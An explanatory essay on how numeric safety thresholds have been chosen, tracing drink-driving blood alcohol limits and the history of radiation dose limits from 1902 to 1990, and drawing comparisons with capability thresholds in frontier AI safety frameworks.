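# How Numeric Safety Thresholds Are Chosen, and What That Predicts for AI Capability Thresholds

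## The parts of a numeric safety threshold

A numeric safety threshold is a stated level of a measured quantity at which a rule forbids something or requires action. Examples include speed limits, the 5 rem of radiation that a US nuclear worker may receive in a year, the 90 percent cut in exhaust pollutants that Congress required of carmakers in 1970, and the 8 percent minimum capital ratio in international banking rules.

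AI developers now write thresholds too, in frontier safety frameworks, which are their published policies on which model capabilities call for which safeguards. A capability threshold is a level of model ability at which a framework requires stronger safeguards or a halt. *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, an issue brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, gives the example of a system that can explain clearly how to synthesize a highly lethal and transmissible pathogen.

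These thresholds are only a few years old. The main reason to look at older numbers is that some of them have been through decades of dispute and revision. Not everyone accepts the comparison. The OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* describes a session at the AI Action Summit where people from the nuclear and aviation industries met AI developers and officials. Participants pointed out that frontier AI systems are new, keep changing, have very general uses and have left little data on past incidents. Some replied that the nuclear industry was also new when people there started to discuss thresholds.

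### Five choices in a drink-driving law

Whoever writes a numeric threshold has to choose the harm to prevent, the proxy (the quantity measured in place of the harm), the level, the test procedure, and the consequence of crossing the level. Drink-driving law is a convenient example of all five.

The harm is road crashes, but a legislature still has to decide which crashes to count. *Alcohol Limits for Drivers* (1991), a report to Congress by the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), reports that alcohol raises the risk of severe crashes more than the risk of minor ones. The risk therefore rises more steeply with alcohol if the legislature counts only deaths than if it also counts minor crashes.

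The proxy is the concentration of alcohol in the body, which US law states in grams per 100 millilitres of blood. It is a good but imperfect proxy, because two drivers with the same reading can differ a good deal in how badly they drive. People who drink regularly show less effect from a given amount than people who rarely drink, and alcohol impairs behaviour more while its concentration is rising than while it is falling.

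US states often set their first blood alcohol limits for drivers at 0.15 or higher, a level at which virtually every driver is severely impaired. Most had lowered the limit to 0.10 by 1991. The limit is now 0.08 in every state except Utah, which lowered its limit to 0.05 at the end of 2018, according to the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's news release *Utah's stricter alcohol limit linked to lasting drop in alcohol-related crashes* (2026).

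The test procedure is an easily overlooked part of a threshold. Police often test breath, and US practice treats the alcohol in 210 litres of breath as equal to the alcohol in 100 millilitres of blood, a ratio of 2,100 to 1. Singapore has a separate limit for each. Sun (2026), in *Lower alcohol limits, jail for first-time drink-driving offenders proposed*, reported that the Ministry of Home Affairs wants to cut the blood limit from 80 to 30 milligrams per 100 millilitres and the breath limit from 35 to 15 micrograms per 100 millilitres. The present limits imply a ratio of about 2,290 to 1 and the proposed limits a ratio of 2,000 to 1. The difference is probably due to rounding, but the breath limit would fall by 57 percent and the blood limit by 62.5 percent, so drivers near the limit would do slightly better on one test than on the other.

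A draft Italian road code, now before parliamentary committees, shows the same thing more openly. It would keep the limit at 0.5 grams per litre (0.05 in US units). But *Alcoltest, cambia il Codice della strada* (Limoncelli, 2026) explains that police would subtract 2 percent from every reading before comparing it with the limit, so a driver with a reading of 0.51 would pass. Sky TG24's *Alcoltest, proposta soglia di tolleranza nel nuovo Codice della Strada* (2026) likens the margin to the allowance Italy has long made in enforcing speed limits.

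US states have used two kinds of law to set the consequence of exceeding the level. Under a "per se" law, driving above the level is itself the offence, however well the person was driving. Under a "presumptive" law, the court presumes that a driver above the level was impaired, and the driver may try to prove otherwise. *Legislative History of .08 Per Se Laws* (Rodriguez-Iglesias, Wiliszowski and Lacey, 2001), a study sponsored by NHTSA, shows how much the consequence can matter. Rhode Island adopted 0.08 in 2000, but a first offence was not a crime there, and offenders at 0.08 faced lighter sanctions than offenders at 0.10. NHTSA's lawyers concluded that these consequences were too weak for the state to qualify for the federal grants offered to states with a 0.08 law, even though it had adopted the right number.

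### Limits and triggers

A limit is a threshold that nobody may exceed, while a trigger is one that people may cross, provided that a stated response follows. The per se level is a limit. The presumptive level is closer to a trigger, because the reading does not settle the driver's guilt and only requires the court to start from a presumption. One set of rules can contain both. By 1991, US drivers of heavy trucks and buses could not drive with any alcohol in their bodies, and a conviction at 0.04 or above also led to disqualification.

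Capability thresholds are mostly triggers. The OECD account describes thresholds in general as points set in advance, above which people think more mitigation is necessary. The Frontier Model Forum describes capability thresholds as marking where a model may pose unacceptable risk "absent mitigation measures". A developer may therefore build a model that crosses the threshold if the safeguards are ready. If no adequate safeguards exist, the trigger works as a limit. Unlike a driver who exceeds a speed limit, a developer whose model crosses a trigger commits a breach only by failing to respond as required.

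### Risk thresholds and proxies

A rule-maker can also try to skip the proxy and set a risk threshold, which states the acceptable probability of a given severity of harm. In the standard example, the US Federal Aviation Administration asks that failures which would prevent continued safe flight and landing have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. A billion hours is about 114,000 years, too long to test by flying, so engineers have to calculate the probability. They can do so because aviation has plenty of data and its failure modes are well understood.

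For AI, the Frontier Model Forum judges that estimates of this kind are not yet reliable. At the other extreme is a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which a model falls under a rule. Computation is easy to measure, and so far models trained with more of it have tended to be more capable. But its link to harm is loose, because better algorithms can produce a dangerous model with less computation and plenty of large models may be harmless. Capability sits somewhere in between. Testers can measure it more easily than risk, and it says more about possible harm than computation does, which is why most frameworks use it. The Forum calls this an effective compromise. (Its members include companies that write these frameworks, so some allowance is due, though the reasoning seems sound.)

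The blood-alcohol level is the same sort of compromise. Legislators would like to forbid driving with, say, more than twice the normal risk of a crash, but no roadside device measures that risk.

### A curve without a step

To convert an acceptable risk into a level of the proxy, a rule-maker needs a dose-response curve, which shows how much harm to expect at each level of exposure. *Drug and Alcohol Crash Risk* (Compton and Berning, 2015) contains one of the more careful curves for alcohol. For 20 months, research teams in Virginia Beach, Virginia, went to crashes at all hours and asked the drivers for breath samples. One week after each crash, they returned to the same spot at the same time of day and sampled two drivers going in the same direction who had not crashed. They obtained 10,221 breath tests. Of the drivers who crashed, 2.83 percent had an alcohol level over 0.08, compared with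 0.38 percent of the others.

The table shows their estimates of relative risk, adjusted for age and sex, next to some legal limits. Rodriguez-Iglesias and colleagues listed the foreign limits dated 2001, and several countries may have changed theirs since.

| Alcohol level | Crash risk relative to a sober driver | Lines drawn here |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.85 | Sweden (2001) |
| 0.03 | 1.20 | Singapore (proposal, 2026) |
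| 0.04 | 1.60 | US truck and bus drivers (disqualification) |
| 0.05 | 2.07 | Utah, Italy; France, Germany and Australia (2001) |
| 0.08 | 3.93 | Other US states; Canada and the United Kingdom (2001) |
| 0.10 | 5.64 | Most US states in 1991 |
| 0.15 | 12.18 | Early US laws |

The risk climbs steadily. Between 0.04 and 0.09, each additional 0.01 multiplies it by 1.2 to 1.3. IIHS president David Harkey has said that crash risk "spikes noticeably at 0.05%", but these figures do not show a spike there. A fitted model produced them, though, and it would smooth over a small step. The raw data are also thin in the disputed range. Only 18 drivers who crashed and 23 who did not had readings from 0.05 up to 0.08.

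A better reason to doubt that a step exists is that different skills are impaired at different blood alcohol levels, as NHTSA found when it reviewed laboratory studies. In one study, people got worse at dividing their attention at 0.02. Most studies of tracking a moving object found a substantial decline only from 0.05, and there was little reliable evidence that the ability to stay watchful over a long period suffers below 0.08. Total impairment across many skills and many people will therefore tend to rise smoothly. NHTSA concluded that there is no level above which all drivers are dangerous and below which they are safe.

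If the risk curve has no step, data alone cannot settle where the threshold belongs. Let R(x) be the relative crash risk at alcohol level x, and let r be the highest relative risk lawmakers will accept. The threshold is the x at which R(x) = r. Researchers can estimate R, but they cannot discover r, because it depends on how much people value a drink with dinner and a safe road home. On this curve, accepting a doubling of risk puts the threshold at about 0.05, and accepting a quadrupling puts it at 0.08. Singapore's proposal amounts to lowering r from roughly 3.9 to 1.2. Participants in the OECD session made the same point about AI. They said that setting a threshold means deciding how safe is safe enough, and that a precise-looking probability can hide how much of that decision is a value judgement.

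R is uncertain as well. An earlier NHTSA study, which Compton and Berning used as a check, estimated a relative risk of 2.66 at 0.10. That is less than half their own estimate, although the two results mostly agree within the statistical margin of error. A lawmaker who accepts a quadrupling of risk would set the limit above 0.10 using the earlier curve. At the low end, Compton and Berning's table shows drivers at 0.02 crashing less often than sober ones. That may well be chance, and it conflicts with NHTSA's view in 1991 that any measurable alcohol raises the risk. Their study also covered a single city and mostly minor crashes. Calibration, which means working out a level from data or a model, can be far off even when everyone agrees on the acceptable risk.

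Rule-makers often respond to this kind of doubt with a safety factor, a number by which they divide a level thought harmful (or harmless) to leave a margin. Someone who took 0.10 as clearly dangerous and applied a safety factor of 2 would get 0.05. Choosing 2 over 3 or 10 is a judgement about caution, and it does not come from the data either. Italy's 2 percent margin has the opposite effect, since it protects the driver against an error in the device.

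### Where the number comes from

If evidence leaves a range of defensible levels, the choice among them has to depend on something else. Any given number can reflect evidence of harm, what the people under the rule and those who enforce it can already achieve, and bargaining.

Evidence clearly influenced alcohol limits for drivers. States gave up 0.15 as researchers learned more about impairment and crashes at lower levels. But evidence does not explain why NHTSA recommended 0.08 as an interim level to states considering lower limits, in the same 1991 report in which it denied that any level was safe. The other half of the report suggests a more likely explanation, which is that 0.08 was practical to enforce. NHTSA had held four regional workshops to ask police, judges, state officials and others how they would cope with limits of 0.08, 0.04 and zero. It concluded that they could adapt to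 0.08 with few problems. At 0.04 or zero, police would struggle to find legal grounds for stopping drivers, and officials might hesitate to enforce a law they thought unpopular. Supporters of 0.08 also stressed that ordinary drinkers would have to change little. They estimated that a 170-pound man would need to drink more than four cans of beer within an hour, on an empty stomach, to reach the limit.

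The bargaining was mostly about whether states would adopt 0.08 at all. Rodriguez-Iglesias and colleagues interviewed legislators, lobbyists and officials in six states, and in all six the opponents had at least one professional lobbyist. Legislators who disliked a bill often avoided voting against it by putting it at the bottom of the agenda, or by asking for a cost estimate and letting the session run out. The supporters had also made compromises. The American Medical Association, for example, supported 0.08 although its official position was 0.05.

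The Senate's version of a 1998 spending bill would have shifted highway construction money to safety programmes in states without an 0.08 law. The House version had no such provision, and negotiators for the two chambers removed it. The next year, *Highway Safety* (1999), a report by Congress's auditors at the GAO, found strong indications that 0.08 laws reduce crashes in combination with other drink-driving laws, but no conclusive evidence that they do so by themselves. In October 2000 Congress nevertheless decided that states without an 0.08 law by 2004 would lose 2 percent of their federal highway money, rising to 8 percent by 2007. Some supportive studies had appeared in the meantime and may have helped, but the money probably mattered more to the states. Only about half of them had an 0.08 law in May 2001, and all of them did by 2005.

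Nothing comparable has happened for 0.05. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, recommended that limit to the states in 2013, but Utah is still the only one to have adopted it. Researchers at IIHS have linked Utah's law to a drop of nearly 9 percent in alcohol-related crashes over four years.

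## The first radiation dose limits, 1902 to 1958

The effects of radiation on people are much harder to study than those of alcohol. Alcohol affects a driver within the hour, so researchers can compare breath readings with crashes and draw a risk curve. A large dose of radiation soon reddens or burns the skin, but a cancer may take 2 to 40 years to appear. The doctors and physicists who proposed the first radiation limits had seen many burns, and for decades they mainly tried to prevent burns and changes in the blood.

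They also had no unit of radiation until 1928, when physicists adopted the roentgen, which measures how strongly X-rays ionize air. The rad (the energy that tissue absorbs) and the rem (the rad, adjusted for how harmful the type of radiation is) came later. For X-rays the three are nearly equal, so the early limits can be compared on one scale. The yearly figures below assume 300 working days or 50 working weeks. For comparison, the average American in the 1990s received about 0.36 rem a year from natural and man-made sources.

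| Year | Limit for workers | Rough yearly equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| 1902 | Too little to fog a photographic plate (about 10 rad a day) | 3,000 rem |
| 1925 | A hundredth of a skin-reddening dose a month | 70 rem |
| 1934 | 0.2 roentgen a day (international) | 60 rem |
| 1934 to 1936 | 0.1 roentgen a day (US) | 30 rem |
| 1950 to 1954 | 0.3 rem a week | 15 rem |
| 1958 | 5 rem for each year of age above 18 | 5 rem on average |

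### A fogged photographic plate

The earliest X-ray operators judged a tube's strength by holding a hand in the beam and seeing how red it got. William Rollins, a Boston dentist, suggested a safer test. According to Lambert's *Radiation*, Rollins put a photographic plate outside the tube and accepted the shielding if the plate had not fogged after seven minutes. The 1902 limit of about 10 rad a day must be a later conversion of this sort of test, since the rad did not yet exist.

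Ten rad a day was roughly the smallest amount that an operator could easily detect, and it was not based on any biological finding. At that rate a worker would accumulate 600 rad every two months, about enough to redden the skin if it came all at once. Rollins probably did not regard the fogging level as safe. Between 1900 and 1904 he published more than 200 papers urging doctors to use the minimum possible exposure. But he needed a test that clinics could run, and they had photographic plates.

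### A hundredth of a skin-reddening dose

The physicist Arthur Mutscheller proposed the first limit that drew on observations of people. He presented it to the American Roentgen Ray Society in 1924 and published it the next year. He sought a "tolerance dose", an amount of radiation that a person could receive indefinitely without visible harm. He used the erythema dose, the smallest amount that reddens the skin, as his reference.

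In the usual account, Mutscheller studied doctors and technicians who worked in well-shielded X-ray rooms. He estimated their exposure from the tube's voltage and current, the filters, their distance from the tube and the time they spent there. They received about a tenth of an erythema dose a month, and none of them showed any sign of injury. For safety, he set the limit at a tenth of that. An erythema dose is roughly 600 rem, so the staff had received about 60 rem a month and the limit was 6. That is 72 rem a year, which historians usually round to 70, or fourteen times what a US nuclear worker may receive today.

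An account from closer to the time leaves out the safety factor. The League of Nations' *Protective Measures against Dangers resulting from the Use of Radium* (1931), by Hermann Wintz and Walther Rump, reported that the staff had absorbed a hundredth of an erythema dose a month and that Mutscheller had taken this as harmless. If that is right, the first tolerance dose was the exposure in good clinics in about 1924, with no safety margin. Both accounts lead to the same limit, but they differ tenfold on how much radiation Mutscheller had seen people tolerate.

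The Swedish physicist Rolf Sievert independently proposed a limit of a tenth of an erythema dose a year, or about 60 rem. This is weaker confirmation than it seems, because he reasoned in much the same way as Mutscheller and could easily have made the same mistakes. The erythema dose was also a rough measure, since it varies with the type of X-ray, the speed of delivery and the person, as Kathren (2002) notes in *Historical Development of the Linear Nonthreshold Dose-Response Model as Applied to Radiation*.

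Other researchers had arrived at very different figures by 1931. One thought staff should receive no more than 1 roentgen a month. Two others had described someone who received about 4 roentgens a day, roughly a hundred times that rate, for six years without ill effects. Wintz believed from his own experience that ten times Mutscheller's level was safe. He and Rump kept to Mutscheller's level anyway, partly out of caution and partly because clinics could meet it. Measurements in Wintz's treatment rooms had never reached that level.

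All of these researchers were looking for harm that appears early. Kathren explains that they thought of radiation as something like sunburn. They believed that nothing happened below some dose, and that the body recovered from a higher dose if the person stayed away from radiation for a while. They knew about cancer. A German doctor had reported a tumour on the hand of an X-ray worker in 1902, and by 1911 the literature contained 94 cases of skin cancer, which had appeared on average nine years after exposure. But most doctors believed that cancer developed only where radiation had first visibly damaged the tissue, so a dose that left the skin intact seemed safe. Medicine also had few examples of a poison that harmed only some of the people exposed to it, and only years later.

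Mutscheller's method was reasonable given those beliefs, but a few years of apparent good health in a small group revealed almost nothing about cancer.

### Two limits in the 1930s

In 1934 the international X-ray protection committee, the forerunner of the International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP), adopted a limit of 0.2 roentgen a day. In *The Evolution of Radiation Protection*, the health physicist Meinhold shows that this is an erythema dose of 600 roentgens divided by 100 and then by 30 days. The committee had converted Mutscheller's fraction into the new unit without adding new evidence about harm.

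The American committee chose 0.1 roentgen a day. Meinhold writes that Lauriston Taylor, the government physicist who had organized the committee, suggested the lower figure because of the uncertainty. *Permissible Dose From External Sources of Ionizing Radiation*, a 1954 National Bureau of Standards handbook by the committee's successor, gives another explanation. A body scatters some X-rays back out through the skin, so a meter on the skin gives a higher reading than a meter hanging in the air at the same spot. Europeans assumed that the limit applied to the reading on the skin, while Americans measured in air and thought that 0.2 was too high for an air reading. The handbook therefore treats the true difference between the two limits as small and irrelevant.

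The two explanations are compatible. The second also shows how loosely the limit was worded. The international committee had not specified where to put the meter, and no U.S. safety code did so until 1946.

Sources disagree about when the American limit began. Meinhold dates it to 1933–1934, the National Academies' *History of Radiation Regulation in Medicine* gives 1936, and the 1954 handbook describes 0.1 roentgen a day as the generally accepted value from 1936 to 1948. The committee published a report on radium protection in 1934 and one on X-rays in 1936. Most likely it agreed on the figure for the first report, and X-ray users adopted it after the second. Meinhold's account fits this, because radium work came up when the committee discussed the number. The physicist Gioacchino Failla supported 0.1 for the body but said that people handling radium would need 5 roentgens a day for their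 fingers, fifty times as much. The committee accepted both figures, and the recorded reason for the higher one is that the work required it.

The committee's members came from the medical societies, the makers of X-ray equipment and the National Bureau of Standards, according to a Federal Radiation Council report put online by the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA 2015). In part, the industry was writing its own rules, but the doctors were also protecting themselves. In the National Bureau of Standards' *X-Ray Measurements and Protection, 1913-1964* (1981), Taylor recalled that radiologists had turned to controls almost in desperation, because they might otherwise have had to give up X-rays. Lambert notes that by 1934 more than 200 radiologists had died of cancers that colleagues attributed to radiation.

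The 0.1 limit was originally meant to protect the staff of X-ray therapy rooms. When the Manhattan Project began, its managers applied the limit to a new industry with new kinds of radiation.

### Radium and plutonium

Radium that enters the body tends to stay there, mostly in bone, and irradiates the tissue from inside. The women who painted luminous watch dials during and after the First World War shaped their brushes to a point with their lips and swallowed radium as they worked. Researchers later recorded 55 bone cancers among nearly 3,000 of them. Other people drank radium deliberately, and Americans bought 400,000 bottles of one radium tonic between 1925 and 1930.

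Coursey points out in *The National Bureau of Standards and the Radium Dial Painters* that few scientists at the time could measure radium accurately. In the 1930s the physicist Robley Evans developed a way to measure it in a living person, and by 1941 there were results for 27 people. Seven had less than 0.5 microgram in their bodies and showed no effect. The other 20 had between 1.2 and 23 micrograms and had injuries of varying severity. The committee took 1 microgram as the point at which harm began and divided it by ten to get a limit of 0.1 microgram.

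To decide how much risk was acceptable, committee members then asked themselves whether they would be comfortable if their own children carried that amount, and they all agreed that they would. In Meinhold's version, they asked this about "our wife or daughter".

This limit had far better evidence behind it than Mutscheller's. Evans had measured doses in both injured and uninjured people, and the two groups' doses did not overlap. But the uninjured group had only seven people. If a dose injured a third of those who received it, seven people would still have about a 6 percent chance of all escaping injury. The factor of ten was meant to cover doubts like this, and it seems to have worked well. The limit was still essentially unchanged in 1995, and Kathren considers Evans's work clear evidence that bone cancer from radium has a threshold.

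Scientists then used radium to set a limit for plutonium, for which they had no human data. In 1944 they proposed 5 micrograms, or 0.3 microcurie (a microcurie measures how many atoms decay each second). They reasoned that plutonium would settle in bone, as radium does, and that 5 micrograms of it would give off energy there at the same rate as 0.1 microgram of radium. Animal experiments soon showed that plutonium was more harmful than this calculation implied, and in 1945 the Manhattan Project therefore cut the limit to 0.06 microcurie. Hanford, the site that made the plutonium, went down to 0.03, apparently as extra caution, so the limit fell tenfold within about a year.

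### The cuts after the war

In December 1946 the American committee reorganized itself as the National Committee on Radiation Protection (NCRP). Its members now included representatives of the armed forces and the Atomic Energy Commission alongside the doctors and manufacturers, but no trade union representatives. A subcommittee under Failla met in Chicago in June 1948 and decided to halve the limit for X-rays.

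The new limit was 0.3 roentgen a week, or about 15 rem a year. This was half the old limit, which allowed 0.1 roentgen a day, or 0.6 in a six-day week. The new limit applied to the blood-forming organs, which the subcommittee considered the most sensitive. The skin could receive 0.6 a week, and the hands and feet 1.5. People over 45 could receive double, presumably because they had less time left for a delayed injury to appear and were less likely to have more children.

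The 1954 handbook lists the reasons for the cut. Although nobody had found injuries in workers who stayed within 0.1 roentgen a day, doctors had not followed them long enough to be sure that a lifetime at that level was safe. Large experiments on mice and rats also suggested that the safety factor was smaller than the committee had once thought. Newer machines and materials gave off more penetrating radiation, which delivered large doses to the internal organs. A larger share of the population was also now exposed, which mattered for heredity.

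These are good reasons for a lower limit, but none justifies a factor of two in particular. The animal results might have supported three or five just as well. The subcommittee wrote "a factor of about 2", which suggests its members knew they were choosing a round number.

The new figure spread quickly. Failla's group informally agreed on values with British colleagues in September 1948. American, British and Canadian experts accepted the main recommendations at Chalk River, Ontario, in 1949, and the ICRP adopted the essentials in London in 1950, with separate entries for the whole body, the critical tissues and partial exposure. The NCRP published its own full report only in September 1954, after many people had been using the numbers for years. Much of this international agreement therefore reflects several committees accepting the same work in turn, and should not count as independent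 confirmation.

The idea behind the number changed as well. At Chalk River the experts concluded that any dose might carry some risk, an early step towards the linear no-threshold model. In 1954 the NCRP replaced "tolerance dose" with "permissible dose", defined as a dose "not expected to cause appreciable bodily injury" at any time in a person's life, in the light of present knowledge. It also strongly recommended keeping exposure at the lowest practicable level in all cases, a forerunner of the ALARA rule. Once it stopped assuming that a tolerance dose existed, the NCRP could no longer present a limit as the edge of safety, and it had to judge how much injury counted as "appreciable".

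### Heredity, fallout and the 1958 limits

Failla's subcommittee had left open how much radiation the whole population should receive during its reproductive years. Geneticists had shown that high doses of radiation cause mutations in fruit flies and mammals. Many of them argued that such damage added up over a lifetime and rose in proportion to the dose, with no safe level. Two prominent geneticists, Hermann Muller and Curt Stern, sat on the subcommittee. At its last meeting, in December 1952, members discussed the question at length, found it too controversial to settle, and asked the geneticists for a separate report.

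An early analysis of births to atomic bomb survivors in Japan found an apparent shift in the ratio of boys to girls, which seemed to support the geneticists. Researchers watched this ratio because a harmful mutation on a mother's X chromosome is more dangerous to a son, who has no second X chromosome to compensate.

In March 1954, the United States tested a hydrogen bomb called Bravo in the Pacific, and fallout reached the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*. Meinhold attributes the next round of limits to fallout, outspoken scientists and public concern. The US National Academy of Sciences, Britain's Medical Research Council and the United Nations each set up a committee on radiation.

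The American and British committees both advised that workers should receive no more than 50 roentgens by the age of 30. The age reflects concern about heredity, since most parents at the time had their children by about 30. The American committee would have allowed another 50 roentgens by the age of 40, and the British committee a total of 200 over a lifetime.

The ICRP and NCRP brought in their new limits in 1957 and 1958. A worker's total dose in rem could not exceed

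5 × (age − 18).

This formula allowed 60 rem by age 30, 110 by 40 and 235 by 65, in each case slightly more than the two committees had advised. The 5 rem a year therefore looks like the hereditary ceiling rounded up, since 50 rem spread over the twelve working years from 18 to 30 is 4.2 rem a year. Because the 5 rem was an average, a worker could receive up to 3 rem in any 13 weeks, or 12 in a year, provided the running total stayed within the formula.

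The NCRP recommended a limit of 0.5 rem a year for the public, a tenth of the average allowed for workers. Early protection committees had thought mainly about people exposed at work, but fallout reached everyone. Hereditary damage also gave the committees a reason to be stricter with larger groups, because the number of damaged genes in a population depends on both the number of people exposed and the dose to each. That argument supports a lower limit for the public but doesn't establish that it should be ten times lower. The committees had already used a tenth for workers who were minors, and ten was the customary safety factor in the field.

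They set a separate limit of 5 rem over 30 years for the average dose to the whole population. That is about 0.17 rem a year, a thirtieth of the workers' average. The American genetics committee had suggested 10 roentgens by age 30 from all sources except natural background. The 5 rem limit was presumably lower to leave room for medical X-rays. The British committee had proposed twice the natural background, which compares the new exposure with one people already live with and avoids estimating any harm.

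Later analyses showed that the early reading of the Japanese births, the best-known human evidence for the threefold cut of 1958, was wrong. By 1961 specialists generally accepted that they had overestimated the genetic risk, and as late as 1995 nobody had observed hereditary damage from radiation in humans. It was still reasonable to worry about hereditary damage, because the animal experiments were sound.

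Evidence influenced the direction of these limits more clearly than their levels. New findings generally led to lower limits, although Lambert argues that the limits often lagged years behind clear evidence of harm. He adds that after the war, experts were under pressure to choose limits that would not appear to hold back nuclear power and weapons. That pressure may have kept the limits higher, but it did not prevent two large cuts in ten years.

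Leukaemia illustrates the lag. In 1944 two American researchers reported that doctors died of or developed leukaemia 1.7 times as often as other men, and attributed this to radiation. The committees of 1957 and 1958 knew of the link but could not yet quantify the risk, so they used the hereditary risk, which they thought they could quantify. The ICRP later defended the same limit of 5 rem a year on the basis of cancer risk.

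## Radiation dose limits since 1958

The limit of 5 rem a year came from a concern about heredity that did not last long. By 1961 researchers were finding more leukaemia than expected among survivors of the atomic bombs, and later they found more solid tumours too. The committees now had a harm they could count in people, but they had already set a limit. That limit still applies to US workers, although the reasons for it have changed several times.

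### A straight line through zero

The survivors had received their doses almost at once, and the informative doses were large. Radiation workers receive small doses over many years. To get from one to the other the committees needed an assumption, and in its recommendations of 1966 the ICRP adopted the linear no-threshold model (LNT). Under LNT, cancer risk rises in proportion to dose, starting from zero:

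extra risk of fatal cancer = risk per rem × dose in rem.

Suppose 1,000 people receive 100 rem each, causing 10 extra deaths. The risk per rem is then 1 in 10,000, and the model predicts one extra death if 10,000 people receive 1 rem each or if 100,000 people receive a tenth of a rem each. The prediction depends only on the total dose, so specialists add up doses in person-rem.

The ICRP accepted that LNT was unproven and that a threshold might exist, but chose the model because it was unlikely to understate the risk. By 2007 it could point out that cancer among the survivors was proportional to dose down to about 10 rad. Below that, ordinary cancers hide any effect. *Reforming and Modernizing the NRC's Radiation Protection Framework*, a rule that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) proposed in July 2026, treats this as a problem of signal and noise. About 20 percent of Americans die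 of solid cancers. At a risk of 4 in 10,000 per rem, roughly the modern estimate, one extra rem would raise that to 20.04 percent. A study would need about 4 million people with that dose to distinguish the increase from chance, even if researchers knew exactly how many would have died without it. A slight difference in smoking would still ruin the result. Cells also repair damaged DNA, so small doses may do less harm than LNT implies.

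Under LNT, a worker who receives 4 rem when the limit is 5 rem still runs a risk, and someone has to decide how much effort to put into reducing it. In 1959 the ICRP asked for doses to be kept "as low as practicable". It later changed this to "as low as reasonably achievable", taking economic and social factors into account, and the principle became known as ALARA.

In principle, ALARA stops requiring dose reductions once they cost more than is reasonable. In *NRC Affirms Science Behind Radiation Standards*, Zhang (2026) reports that the NRC gives $5,200 per person-rem as an example of a reasonable cost. At that rate, a shield that would spare 20 workers 0.1 rem a year each for ten years, or 20 person-rem in total, would be worth buying for up to $104,000. Assuming 4 cancer deaths per 10,000 person-rem, the NRC's figure amounts to $13 million for each death avoided.

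### The safe-industry comparison

In 1977 the ICRP set out to base its limits formally on risk. It treated injuries such as skin burns separately, because they occur only above a certain dose and a low enough limit can prevent them entirely. Cancer has no such dose under LNT, so the ICRP had to choose an acceptable risk, and it looked for one that people already accepted at work.

Accidents in industries with a reputation for safety killed about 1 worker in 10,000 each year. The bomb survivors suggested a cancer death risk of about 1 in 10,000 per rem. The ICRP assumed that under a 5 rem limit the average worker would receive less than 1 rem a year. The calculation is short:

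1 in 10,000 per rem × less than 1 rem a year = less than 1 in 10,000 a year.

The average radiation worker was therefore no worse off than the average worker in a safe industry, and the limit could stay at 5 rem. (The ICRP did drop the old age formula, so 5 rem became a ceiling for each year instead of an average over a career.)

A worker who receives the full limit of 5 rem in a year, however, incurs a risk of 5 in 10,000, five times the benchmark. Someone who received 5 rem every year from 18 to 65 would accumulate 235 rem and a risk of about 1 in 43. The ICRP had a partial defence, since safe industries also have some jobs that are more dangerous than average, and a fatal accident at 30 takes away more years of life than a fatal cancer at 70. Still, the comparison justifies an average dose of 1 rem and gives no reason to set the limit at 5. If average doses had stayed below 1 rem under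 a limit of 4 or 7, the same argument would have supported that limit. It seems very likely that the ICRP started from the existing limit and looked for a way to defend it.

The argument also requires the average dose to stay at a fifth of the maximum, which the limit alone does not ensure. In practice, the average stayed there partly because many jobs involve little radiation and partly because of ALARA, the principle of keeping doses as low as reasonably achievable.

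### The 1990 revision

During the 1980s physicists recalculated the doses at Hiroshima and Nagasaki. They revised the ratio of neutrons to gamma rays from the bombs, and the survivors' estimated doses fell, so the same cancers were attributed to less radiation. The survivors were also getting older, and new data showed higher rates of some cancers than researchers had expected. Together these changes raised the estimated risk for workers from about 1 to about 4 in 10,000 per rem.

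The table shows how many workers in 10,000 would eventually die of cancer from one year's exposure.

| Dose in the year | Deaths per 10,000, 1977 estimate | Deaths per 10,000, 1990 estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 rem | 0.25 | 1 |
| 1 rem | 1 | 4 |
| 2 rem | 2 | 8 |
| 5 rem | 5 | 20 |

The ICRP asked at what dose most people would consider the consequences for a worker unacceptable. Had it kept its benchmark of 1 in 10,000, it would have had to show that average doses were below 0.25 rem. Schieber, Schneider and colleagues (2005) trace its reasoning in *Analysis of the Criteria Used by the International Commission on Radiological Protection*. A worker who received 5 rem every year would accumulate about 240 rem. On the ICRP's figures, the worker would lose 1.1 years of life expectancy on average and have a more than 8 percent chance of dying from the radiation. The ICRP thought people would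 widely see this as excessive, and that the dose over a working lifetime should not exceed 100 rem, which is 2 rem a year for 50 years.

It therefore recommended no more than 10 rem over any five years, an average of 2 rem a year. The revision rejected 5 rem as a regular annual dose but kept it as the maximum for any single year.

The cut was smaller than the new evidence implied. The estimated risk of a given dose had gone up by a factor of four, but the ICRP lowered the limit by a factor of two and a half. A worker at the new limit ran an estimated risk of 8 in 10,000 a year, compared with 5 in 10,000 at the old limit on the old estimate. To keep the risk at its 1977 level, the ICRP would have needed a limit of 1.25 rem.

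The estimate of 4 in 10,000 contains a judgement. Pretre and Stoll (1995) explain in *Is the rationale behind the new dose limits of ICRP still valid?* that the ICRP used data from the two cities but halved the risk to allow for radiation doing less harm per rem when people receive it slowly. Without the halving, the estimate would have been 8 in 10,000.

### Reasons for some 25 numbers

Schieber and colleagues, at a French radiation protection research centre, reviewed more than the worker limit. After 1990 the ICRP had published nine reports containing different kinds of numerical values, and it wanted to select a few that would cover the rest, which would remain valid. The researchers counted about 25 values and looked up the reason the ICRP had given for each. Where they found no explicit reason, they sometimes supplied their own interpretation. The ICRP later issued a version of the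 review as supporting guidance, titled *Analysis of the criteria used by the International Commission on Radiological Protection* (2007).

Neither the worker limit nor the ICRP's public limit of 0.1 rem a year was based on a single risk figure. The public limit rested partly on a judgement about unacceptable consequences and partly on natural background radiation. Excluding radon, people receive about 0.1 rem a year from natural sources, and at least twice that in some high-altitude places. A new source that adds 0.1 rem a year therefore increases a person's exposure no more than moving to one of those places would. The comparison is sensible, but the ICRP acknowledged that it doesn't justify the extra exposure.

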